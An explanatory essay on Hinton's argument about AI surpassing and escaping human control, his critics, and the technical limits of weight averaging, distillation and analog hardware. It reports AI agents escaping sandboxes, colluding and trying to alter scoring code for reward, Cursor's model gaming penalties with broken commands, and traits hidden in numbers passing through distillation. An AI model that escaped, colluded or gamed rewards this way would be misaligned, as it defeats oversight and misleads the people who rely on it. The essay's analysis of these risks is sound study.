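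Hinton also said on *Firing Line* that researchers used to make AI smarter by changing the structure of networks and how they learn, but that AI has now begun to do this work itself. As an example, he said that AI writes almost all the code at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. This supports the first conclusion without any comparison between brains and computers. Even if today's machines learn less well than brains, they could help to design successors that learn better. He also warned that people can follow much of current systems' thinking only because it is in English, and that the systems will develop languages of their own. Because people can hardly correct a plan they can't read, this warning belongs to the second stage of the argument.

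Hinton has long discussed whether AI can have subjective experience, and he now gives the question more time. In his abstract in MIT CSAIL's *Living with Alien Beings*, he says the public isn't more frightened because of two beliefs: that language models are "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability without understanding them, and that AI cannot have experiences, emotions or genuine desires. His argument about control doesn't strictly need machine experience, since a system could pursue survival as a subgoal without feeling anything, but he discusses it to counter the second belief, which he sees as a reason for complacency.

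Hinton's recommendations have changed the most. In 2023 he asked for research into how to ensure that digital systems never want control. By January 2026 his subtitle was "How we can coexist with superintelligent AI" (Queen's University's *Living with Alien Beings* (2026)), and he was proposing that developers give AI systems a maternal instinct, so that they "care more about us than they do about themselves" (BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*). With this proposal, he accepts that machines will be in charge and seeks to change what they want.

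*Smarter Than Us* opens with a letter from a mother whose teenage daughter was so frightened by Hinton's warnings that she couldn't sleep. Hinton told *Firing Line* that he wants readers to respond by demanding regulation. According to the publisher's description, he had believed for decades that machines would eventually surpass people, and only the speed surprised him. That is a milder reversal than the sudden switch he described in May 2023. The two accounts are compatible if he had always expected machines to surpass people, but by becoming more like brains.

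## The people who disagree with him, and where they part

Hinton's critics disagree with different parts of his argument. Some doubt that today's kind of neural network will ever surpass people. Others expect machines to surpass people eventually, but either don't think people will lose control of them or think talk of extinction distracts from more immediate harms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree with Hinton that machines will surpass people and that this is dangerous, but find him too hopeful about what to do next. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, makes separate arguments against his views on the technology and the danger.

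### What today's networks may lack

LeCun built the convolutional network in the late 1980s and later spent twelve years as chief AI scientist at Meta. He left to start AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion to build world models, systems that learn to predict how the physical world will change, including in response to their own actions. At a Paris conference in July 2026, he argued that large language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

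In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun compared the amount of text used to train a large model with the amount of data a child takes in through sight. The training text then came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerve carries 20 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly fifty times as much. In the same interview, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he said four capacities are essential to intelligence: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning.

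The byte count is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of what reaches the eye in one second is nearly the same as in the second before. LeCun thinks this repetition helps, because it gives a learner regularities to find. But people born blind receive none of those bytes and still learn how objects behave, so the quantity can't be what matters most. LeCun's point about the kind of data is better, because a child can push a cup off a table and see what happens, while text provides only descriptions of cups falling.

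Hinton doesn't think a shortage of data will stop language models. According to Fortune (2026), he argued in June that a model can reason from its existing beliefs to a new conclusion, and that if the conclusion contradicts something else it believes, it can train on that error. On this view, models "can get hugely smarter without a lot more data". This should work well in mathematics, where a contradiction always means something is wrong. It is a less complete answer to LeCun, because beliefs about the physical world can be consistent and still false.

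In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The result challenges both sides of the debate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant what many people thought it did. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, gives two main reasons. Alpöge guided the work for months, and in Marcus's view current AI could not have done it alone. The work also relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Lean over several years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable. Marcus compared the proof to Deep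 Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess.

A month earlier, Marcus had been less sure how to interpret such results. When OpenAI released a large batch of new mathematics in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system might be a legitimate step towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities) or a clever use of Lean that would not generalise at all. OpenAI had published too little about its method for anyone to tell.

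His point about guidance concerns how one proof came about, and a later system may need less help. His point about checking is more fundamental. Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for over twenty years, largely accepts it but draws the opposite lesson. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, which "unfortunately" includes making AI better at making AI. He compared the proof to a company's announcement that it had produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon but comes from a process that might go further.

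Much of AI research can be tested in this way, since a programmer can run code against tests and a new training method either lowers the error or doesn't. Choosing which problems to work on is harder to score. Marcus may therefore be right that we can infer little about negotiating contracts from success at proofs, but Hinton's first conclusion could still hold if machines became good enough at AI research to design successors without the present gaps.

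Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, mainly studies abstraction, the ability to see what different cases have in common. In 2025 she and her colleagues tested AI models on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. They scored the answers and also asked the models to state the rule. When the researchers presented the grids as text, some models matched people's accuracy, but even the best models' rules often relied on surface features and captured the intended idea far less often than people's rules did. When they presented the grids as pictures, accuracy fell sharply, though the models often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' capacity for abstraction on the text version and understated it on the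 picture version.

If Lean has checked a proof, the proof is correct even if the system found it by a shortcut. Shortcuts matter where nobody can check the answer and where conditions change, because a rule that only happened to fit the examples will then fail. Mitchell's results are a reason not to infer human-like thinking from a high score, but they don't show a limit on what the next model can do.

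### Smarter machines that stay under control

LeCun dislikes the term AGI, but he said in a talk at MIT that machines would eventually surpass human intelligence "in all domains where humans are intelligent", according to the summary *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*. He agreed with many safety researchers that nobody can reliably control language models, but he thought the models were too weak to be a threat. He compared worrying about superhuman AI with worrying about turbojet safety in 1920.

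*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sketches his alternative, a system whose objectives people design. The system would use its world model to predict the results of possible actions. A cost module would score how bad each predicted result was, and a planner would search for the actions with the lowest total score. The designers would write part of the cost module by hand and fix it permanently. If harming people always got a high score, the system would avoid plans that harm people, however clever it became. A language model, by contrast, produces one piece of text after another without checking a plan against fixed objectives like these.

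The design is attractive, but much depends on whether anyone can write the list. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the design might lead to kind and controllable machines, but only after someone solves a hard technical problem in the fixed part of the cost module. A programmer can easily define a low battery, but harm to a person is much harder to define, particularly when the system has learned its own way of representing people and the programmer doesn't know where in the network to look. Yudkowsky and Soares complain in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, that LeCun's main presentation of the plan has so few specifics that it is hard to criticise.

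In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun in October blaming the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". On *Firing Line* in November, Hinton described what was apparently the same episode very differently. In 观察者网's translation, he said agents escaped their limits, colluded, and tried to get into another company's systems to alter the code that scored their work, so that they would be rewarded without solving the problem properly.

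The two accounts are closer than they sound. Agents that break into a company because somebody rewarded them for a score are following their objective, which is what worries Hinton. LeCun is right that better sandboxes would probably have stopped these particular agents. The real disagreement is over whether sandboxes can keep improving as fast as the agents do. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had also criticised the laboratories' grasp of cybersecurity, but saw their weakness there as one of the main reasons AI might do great harm.

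Fei-Fei Li, who works on computer vision at Stanford University, has a different objection, about how to govern AI. In PBS's *Fei-Fei Li* (2025), the transcript of her *Firing Line* interview, she says that claims that AI will end humanity and claims that it can do no wrong are both hyperbole, and a poor basis for policy. Her examples are fire and cars. Early cars killed many people, and governments introduced speed limits and seat belts instead of shutting down the manufacturers. She wants lawmakers to leave research fairly free and put guardrails around products as they approach the public, starting with existing regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration.

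Regulators can see harms such as a biased medical system or a car that fails to notice a pedestrian, and they can test whether a rule has helped. No one can yet test a rule against extinction this way. But seat belts came after accidents that society as a whole survived, and Hinton worries about a first accident that it might not survive. Guardrails close to the consumer also would not have caught the agents Hinton described, which escaped while their developer was still evaluating them.

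Andrew Ng, who helped to found Google's deep-learning research group, argues that safety is a property of an application, not of a technology. In his newsletter in early 2025, he pointed out that the same kind of electric motor can go into a dialysis machine or a bomb. He therefore wants governments to regulate harmful uses and not the development of models. The comparison works less well for an AI agent that chooses its own steps than for a motor whose use a person decides.

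Li and Ng both treat AI as a tool. Li told PBS that "machine values are human values." Hinton disagrees because he thinks people know only part of what a network learns. If he is right, a machine may not end up with the values people try to give it.

### The case that Hinton is too hopeful

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Their central claim, quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, is that everyone will die if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". Hinton, by contrast, has put the chance that AI wipes people out at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune.

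They start from the same fact as Hinton, that developers train a network but do not design what it learns. Many different aims could produce the same good behaviour in training. Once the system is far more capable, it has options that training never covered, and its aims may lead it to behave very differently. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an essay on the companion website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they conclude that a machine that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice.

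The same essay considers a machine that cares about people a little. People who love nature might still remove its parasites if they could, and a machine that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise edit people to suit its other preferences. It might grant wishes so literally that somebody soon wished for a disaster, or hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to illustrate their claim that very few ways of caring about people would turn out well for people, not to predict what a machine would do.

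Hinton hopes to give machines something like a maternal instinct. He told *Firing Line* that he thinks developers could train models to care about people, and that hardly anyone is researching how. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this may be possible in principle, but they call it a pipe dream for systems that people grow without understanding, especially if companies are racing one another. They want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They explain in the *If Anyone Builds It* piece "Why write a book about superhuman AI as an extinction threat?" that they don't regard the situation as hopeless. Soares said "I hope it's wrong" when Neil deGrasse Tyson introduced the book at an American Museum of Natural History debate.

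Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers parables and theory when a book with that title should be full of evidence. The objection is serious because Yudkowsky and Soares give very little weight to good behaviour by today's models, and it is hard to say what observation before superintelligence would prove them wrong. Their reasoning does show that good behaviour in training is weak evidence about how a far more capable system would behave. But their conclusion that death is near-certain also depends on the claim that almost all the aims such a system could have would be fatal to humans, which they support mainly with examples.

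### Who gains from denying the risk

On *Firing Line*, the presenter, Margaret Hoover, put Li's criticism to Hinton and asked why she was wrong. He answered that some experts had given something up to warn the public, for instance by leaving Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, while others said there was nothing to worry about and governments should not regulate them. He said the people with a vested interest were those who owned AI companies, and that they were also mostly the ones advising the government. He had similarly complained in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* that the big companies were lobbying for less regulation when there was hardly any.

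This doesn't answer Li, who doesn't deny that there is risk and has asked Congress for guardrails since 2023. The division also leaves out the company heads who agree with Hinton. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as signatories of the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Stricter regulation would bind both Altman's and Hassabis's companies.

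In October 2023 Ng said that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction to win rules that would burden their open-source competitors. Hinton replied publicly that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which didn't fit Ng's explanation. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with the risks of AI. But he also called the warnings from Altman and from Anthropic's Dario Amodei "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If the warnings are that bad for business, profit is a poor explanation for them.

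Almost everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. LeCun's company depends on language models being the wrong path, and Hinton has a book coming out. Hinton's argument from motives works best on the question of whom a government should ask about regulation, because a company that would bear the cost of a rule is a poor judge of whether the rule is needed. The argument can't settle whether LeCun is right about world models. Hinton has also given a gentler account of his colleagues. He told Fortune that researchers mostly follow their curiosity from one small problem to the next and don't begin by asking about the future of humanity. If so, they could overlook a danger without having any reason to hide it.

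| Disputed question | Present networks lack something (LeCun, Marcus, Mitchell) | Control is not the main problem (LeCun, Ng, Li) | The danger is greater (Yudkowsky, Soares) | Hinton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will networks of today's kind surpass people? | Not without something more | LeCun says other designs will; Li and Ng stress what AI still can't do | They are on course to | Probably, and soon |
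| Would far smarter machines escape control? | Separate question; LeCun says no | Not if people design and use them well | Yes, by default | Probably |
| Could people make such machines safe? | No shared answer | Yes, with designed objectives or rules on use | Not with current methods | Perhaps, by making them care about people |
| What should governments do? | No shared answer | Regulate uses, not research | Stop anyone building superintelligence | Regulate companies and demand safety research |

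## Can copies of a network pool what they learn?

Hinton attributes much of his change of mind to pooling, which none of these objections addresses. He gave his best-known account of it in May 2023, in an interview for the BBC article *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*. He said that copies of a model learn separately and share their knowledge instantly, as if there were 10,000 people and "whenever one person learnt something, everybody automatically knew it".

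Copies of a network pool what they learn during training, and developers depend on this pooling. But what one copy learns reaches the others in a very diluted form.

### Averaging, step by step

Engineers call the usual method data-parallel training. Each round goes like this:

1. Every copy starts with the same weights.
2. Each copy takes a different batch of examples.
3. Each copy runs forwards and backwards through its own batch and works out its own gradient.
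4. The machines exchange these gradients and compute the average.
5. Every copy changes its weights by the same averaged amount, so all the copies are identical again.

In the simplest case, a network has a single weight w, which starts at 1. It predicts y by multiplying its input x by w, and the error is half the squared difference, as before. Copy A gets an example in which x is 1 and the right answer is 3. It predicts 1, so its gradient is (1 − 3) × 1 = −2. Copy B gets an example in which x is 2 and the right answer is 2. It correctly predicts 2, so its gradient is 0. The average gradient is −1, so with a step size of 0.1 both copies move to w = 1.1. A single model that worked through both examples before changing its weight would also have moved to 1.1.

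Copy B's weight has changed because of an example that copy B never received, which is what Hinton means by sharing. A single model could have learned everything the pooled model did by going through all the examples itself, but it would have taken longer.

Pooling can save a great deal of time. Meta used up to 16,384 processors to train the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each copy of the model took up 128 processors, so there were 128 copies, far fewer than 10,000. Meta estimates that training took 30.84 million processor-hours, or about eleven weeks with all the processors running. One copy working alone at the same speed would have needed about 27 years. Hinton is therefore right that pooling explains how chatbots come to know so much, in the sense that training with a single copy would have taken too long to be practical.

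### Why one copy's lesson barely registers

On its own, copy A would have moved to w = 1.2, but averaging with B's gradient of zero halved the change. If 9,999 copies instead get examples they already answer correctly and only one gets A's example, the average gradient is −0.0002, and every copy moves from 1 to 1.00002. Every copy still learns from the example, but the change is one ten-thousandth of what A would have made on its own.

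Adding the gradients instead of averaging them would keep the full effect of A's example. But if all 10,000 copies got that example, the weight would jump from 1 to 2,001, when the correct value is 3.

A large network can still learn a rare fact from many small weight updates, because it has enough weights to store the fact without disturbing much else, but it needs the repetition. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) compared a model's answers to trivia questions with the number of training documents relevant to each question. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, rose from about 25% with ten relevant documents to over 55% with ten thousand. The word "anything" is therefore too strong in Hinton's claim, quoted by MIT Sloan, that whenever one model learns anything, "all the others know it".

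Extra copies also help less and less. The gradient from a few examples is a noisy guide to the gradient over all of them, and averaging removes noise. Once most of the noise has gone, more copies only confirm a direction that is already clear. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, call the number of examples per round at which this starts to matter the critical batch size. Their approximate rule is

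rounds needed = minimum number of rounds × (1 + critical batch size ÷ examples per round).

Suppose a hypothetical task needs at least 10,000 training rounds and has a critical batch size of 1,000, and each copy of the network handles 100 examples a round.

| Copies | Examples per round | Rounds needed | Speed compared with one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 5.5 times |
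| 100 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 10 times |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,010 | 11 times |

On this task, ten thousand copies learn only 11 times as fast as one. Other tasks support Hinton's case better. McCandlish and colleagues put the critical batch size at tens of thousands for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and at millions for a program learning the video game Dota 2. The critical batch size also grows during training. Varied experience gives noisier gradients, so copies with very different experiences gain more from pooling what they learn.

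### Bits sent and knowledge gained

Hinton's biggest numbers are for bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries each second. According to a transcript published by The Singju Post, he told the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in June 2025 that a sentence carries about 100 bits and people are lucky to transfer ten bits a second, while copies transfer trillions. That same month, he put the copies' advantage at billions of times, while his abstract for the University of Bristol put it at millions, so neither number looks like a measurement.

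His arithmetic is sound, and even cautious. A trillion weights of 16 bits each come to 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, as much information as 160 billion of his sentences. Exchanging them would take nearly four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. A single processor in a modern data centre may have a connection 400 times as fast, which would cut the time to 40 seconds, and a copy spread over 128 such processors could in principle send everything in about a third of a second.

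His figure for people also holds up. Zheng and Meister (2025) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, produces about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. They got similar rates for people playing Tetris and solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded, although the senses take in about a billion bits a second.

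But the number of bits a copy sends doesn't measure how much it has learned. In the example with one weight, copy B sends a 16-bit number just as copy A does, even though B's number is zero and B has learned nothing. Lin, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Gradient Compression*, found that 99.9% of the gradient traffic in ordinary data-parallel training was redundant. They cut the traffic by a factor of 270 to 600 without losing accuracy, so their networks learned as well from far fewer bits.

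A short sentence can convey a lot. A driver who hears "The bridge is closed" can replan a whole journey, because the speaker has already picked out what matters and the driver already knows the roads. Averaging across copies doesn't require anyone to select what matters, and it can pass on skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising a face. That is a considerable advantage over talking, but dividing a trillion by ten doesn't measure how large it is.

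### Copies that drift apart

Averaging every round keeps the copies identical, but averaging can do harm if they first train separately for too long. Without averaging, copy A would end up at w = 3, which fits its own example perfectly, and copy B would stay at 1. Their average is 2, which gives a total error of 2.5 on the two examples, compared with 2 before training. Copies that averaged every round would settle at w = 1.4, where the total error is 1.6.

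Larger networks have a further problem. Suppose a network with one input, one output and two hidden units returns whatever number it receives. Each hidden unit's activity is its total input if that is above zero, and otherwise zero. The first hidden unit has incoming and outgoing weights of +1, and the second has incoming and outgoing weights of −1. If the input is 3, only the first unit is active, and the output is 3. If the input is −3, only the second unit is active. Its activity is 3, which the outgoing weight turns into −3.

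Swapping the two hidden units, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. But if we average the original and swapped networks, every weight becomes (1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0, so the averaged network always returns 0. Both networks were perfect, but they stored the same knowledge in different places. A layer of a thousand units can be arranged in an enormous number of orders, and nothing makes two networks that start from different random weights settle on the same one.

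McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They trained pairs of networks on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits and averaged each pair's weights. The averaged network did better on the full collection of digits than either network alone if the two had started from the same weights, but it did badly if they had started from different random weights. The researchers built federated averaging on this result. In this method, phones or other devices each train on their own data for a while before a server averages their weights. It took 10 to 100 times fewer exchanges than averaging after every step.

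Copies that start from the same weights can't always be pooled by averaging. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained two copies on the same examples in different orders, then measured the error along the straight line between their final weights. If the error stays low all the way, the copies are linearly connected, and their average, the midpoint of the line, also works well. Copies that separated at the very beginning usually weren't linearly connected, but they were if they had first trained as one network, for about 3% of the training with a small image network and 20% with a larger one. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) showed that reordering the units can sometimes linearly connect networks that had never trained together, though it worked best on very wide ones.

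For language models, the best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Douillard and colleagues (2023) trained eight copies separately for 500 steps at a time before combining their weight changes. They measured the result by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next piece of text, so lower is better. DiLoCo scored 15.02, while copies that averaged after every step scored 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. A single model that took eight times as many steps in sequence did slightly better than DiLoCo, at 14.72, but took eight times as long.

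Later work has made the method look more robust. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that DiLoCo still works when some copies miss a round, that it can beat ordinary data-parallel training in some settings, and that it gets more effective as models grow. *DiLoCoX* (2025) adapts it to models with more than 100 billion weights on clusters with slow connections.

Hinton's example of a thousand students who each take a different course requires more than this. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) points out that DiLoCo's copies all pursue one objective, usually predicting the next piece of text, on separate parts of the same dataset. Researchers who merge models trained for different purposes have had to invent ways to stop the models from interfering with one another. Hinton's students fall between these two cases, because they take different courses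 but keep averaging what they learn. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* gives Hinton some support, reporting that DiLoCo performs no worse when its copies train on different kinds of data.

### What chatbots in use do

The weights of ordinary chatbots stay frozen during deployment, so copies do not update one another, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* finds no frontier model that keeps learning in its weights. Hinton's line about 10,000 people is a fair if exaggerated picture of training, but ChatGPT did not learn from each conversation and share what it learned with every other copy.

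Developers have good reasons for this. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists privacy, forgetting, deliberate poisoning of the data, and the difficulty of testing each new version and undoing a bad one. Forgetting is also a safety problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* notes that new learning could gradually overwrite a model's safety training, which is stored in the same weights as everything else. If pooling worked as well as Hinton's line implies, one malicious user could corrupt every copy at once.

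By late 2026 at least one company had found a way to learn from deployment on a large scale. Cursor, which makes programming software, described its method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. Cursor collects billions of pieces of text from people's sessions with its programming model, Composer, and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it, in a cycle that takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in people's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

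This is very close to pooling in Hinton's sense, because one person's session can affect the model that everyone uses later that day. But Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and needs large batches, so a single correction has little effect. Bad habits also spread this way. Cursor at one point discarded sessions in which Composer issued an invalid command, and the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask questions to avoid making risky edits. Cursor changed the rewards to stop both behaviors.

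A model can also learn in use without changing its weights, by writing notes for later instances of itself to read. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that such notes will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. In one respect they fit the line about 10,000 people better than averaging does, because they pass on facts undiluted. If one copy writes down that a web address has changed, every copy that reads the note immediately has the whole fact. But people can also share knowledge by writing it down.

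### Teaching, writing and distillation

Comparing a sentence with a trillion weights ignores how many people can learn from the same text. A book can reach millions of readers over centuries, and ten thousand scientists who publish their results are already pooling what they learn, though slowly. But each reader has to spend hours on the book and learns something slightly different from it. When copies of a network average their weights, only one copy has to learn each lesson, which supports Hinton's argument more strongly than the number of bits does.

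Machines with different layouts also have to teach one another, by distillation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) tested this in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A large network made 67 errors on 10,000 handwritten digits, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller one was trained to match the large network's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the examples used for distillation. At first the smaller network answered "3" too rarely, but after they adjusted the one number that caused this, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to other digits.

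The result supports Hinton's view of how much information those probabilities convey. But distillation is much slower than averaging because the second network needs its own training.

Distillation can transfer unintended traits when the two networks started with the same weights. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The preference generally didn't pass between models with different starting weights.

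Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that explains this in a simple case. Suppose two networks start with the same weights and one then changes slightly. If the other takes a small step towards imitating its outputs, on any input at all, that step cannot move the imitator's weights away from the first network's, and generally moves them closer. Imitation between such networks is therefore partly a form of weight sharing. People can't do this, because no two brains start with the same connections. The result supports Hinton's claim that digital systems have channels that brains lack, but such a channel could as easily pass on a dangerous trait, and nobody reading the numbers would notice it.

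### What would settle the size of the advantage

Hinton's claim compares networks with people, but the experiments so far mostly compare one way of training networks with another. To test the claim directly, researchers could follow his example of a thousand students and give each of a thousand copies of a model a different course. One group of copies would average its weights, a second would use distillation, and a third could only write notes for one another. Every copy would take the exams for all thousand courses, and the researchers would measure the time and computation each group used. Classes of people who divide up a reading list and teach one another could take a smaller version of the test.

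If the copies that averaged their weights did far better than those that wrote notes, Hinton would be right about the source of machines' advantage over people. If the two groups did about equally well, that advantage would come mostly from reading and writing very fast. Even a clear win for averaging would show only how well copies share knowledge, not how much a single network learns from each example or stores in each connection.

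A much easier test would work for chatbots in use. Someone corrects one copy on a fact, and the testers measure how long another copy, talking to a different person and without access to any notes, takes to get the fact right. Hinton's statement to the BBC implies no delay. At Cursor, the delay could hardly be less than five hours, and a single correction might never reach the other copies.

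## Are digital minds immortal, and does it matter?

Digital copies can pool what they learn, and they can also outlive their hardware. "We've figured out how to build beings that are immortal," Hinton said in remarks that MIT Sloan reported. "Immortal" could mean that a model's file survives, that someone can run the model again, that one individual goes on existing, or that the model wants to go on existing. Hinton's engineering argument supports only the first two meanings, and both depend on people looking after the file.

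### Hardware that learns its own quirks

Hinton described the alternative, mortal computation, at the end of the paper that introduced the Forward-Forward algorithm. If chips of the same design no longer had to behave identically, manufacturers could make them cheaply from components that vary in unknown ways, and each chip would learn settings that suit its own components.

Suppose a network works well when one connection has a strength of 0.6. On the first chip, the component delivers 20% more than its setting, so training sets it to 0.5. On a second chip, the matching component delivers 20% less than its setting. Copying the 0.5 to that chip gives a strength of only 0.4, a third too low. Millions of such errors, passed from layer to layer, would ruin the network.

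The first chip learned without anyone measuring its component, which was 20% too strong. Skipping the measurement saves money, but then nobody has the information needed to move the knowledge to another chip. An engineer who measured both components could convert the setting, since 0.75 gives the right strength on the second chip. But measuring every component on every chip would use up much of the saving.

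Hinton's paper also made the case for digital computation, which became his main message a few months later. He wrote that anyone prepared to pay for the energy to run identical models on many machines could share knowledge between them far faster than distillation allows, and that this might take intelligence to a new level.

### What the energy buys

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses roughly 5.3 megawatt-hours in its first thirty years. Training Meta's largest Llama 3 model would have used about 21,600 megawatt-hours, based on the processor-hours Meta reported and the processors' rated maximum of 700 watts each. That is about 4,100 times as much as the brain, not counting cooling or failed experiments.

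But if Hinton is right that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person, the model and the brain used similar amounts of energy for each thing they learned. The company also trains the model only once, however many copies it runs, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning.

Running a trained model can also take little energy. Google estimated in 2025 that the median text question to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, and most people would need longer to write a decent answer. An agent that works for hours uses far more. A server with eight of the processors Meta used can draw 5,600 watts, as much as 280 brains, though it can serve many people at once.

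Hinton is therefore right that brains use less power, but he may overstate their advantage in energy per task. Low power matters a great deal for a robot that has to see, move and think on a battery, but less for a company answering questions from a data centre.

### Analog hardware since 2022

Several groups have built devices that learn to use their own physical quirks, as Hinton suggested. In *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation* (2022), Logan Wright, Tatsuhiro Onodera and colleagues trained a vibrating metal plate, an electronic circuit and a laser system to classify handwritten digits. They ran each example through the real device, so that its quirks affected the answer, and then used an approximate digital model of the device to calculate the corrections. Backpropagation can therefore train hardware without an exact model of it, but in this case it still needed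 an ordinary computer.

In *Backpropagation-free training of deep physical neural networks*, Ali Momeni and colleagues (2023) trained networks without a backward pass. Their method is related to Forward-Forward, and they tried it on systems that compute with sound, light and microwaves. In *Machine learning without a processor*, Sam Dillavou and colleagues (2024) built a transistor circuit in which each connection adjusts itself. The circuit has two copies, one running freely and the other pushed towards the right answer. Each connection responds to the difference between them, somewhat as in a Boltzmann machine. The circuit learned to detect whether exactly one of two inputs was on.

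That is very far from language. *Training of physical neural networks*, a 2025 review by Momeni and colleagues, still described the field as confined to small laboratory demonstrations.

Other engineers train a network digitally and then load it onto analog chips. In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM (2023) spread a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights over five such chips, with accuracy close to the digital version's. Julian Büchel and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, gave language models extra training with artificial noise so that they would tolerate imprecise components. The models had a few billion weights at most, but under simulated hardware noise they performed about as well as ordinary models whose weights had been rounded to four bits.

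This second approach weakens the trade-off, but only for running a trained model. If an analog chip fails, its owner can load the digital original onto another one. The training still took place on digital machines that use a lot of power, so nobody yet has the cheap device Hinton describes, which would learn throughout its life on a few watts. If analog chips make trained models cheaper to run, people will be able to afford more copies, which will help the digital side of his comparison.

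### Could someone copy a brain?

If knowledge can't be copied from a brain only because nobody has measured the parts, better measurement might make copying possible. Hinton's usual answer is that the connection strengths in his brain would be useless to another person, whose neurons behave differently and have different connections. That is a good reason why one person can't load another's knowledge, but it doesn't rule out a simulation that reproduces his neurons along with his connections.

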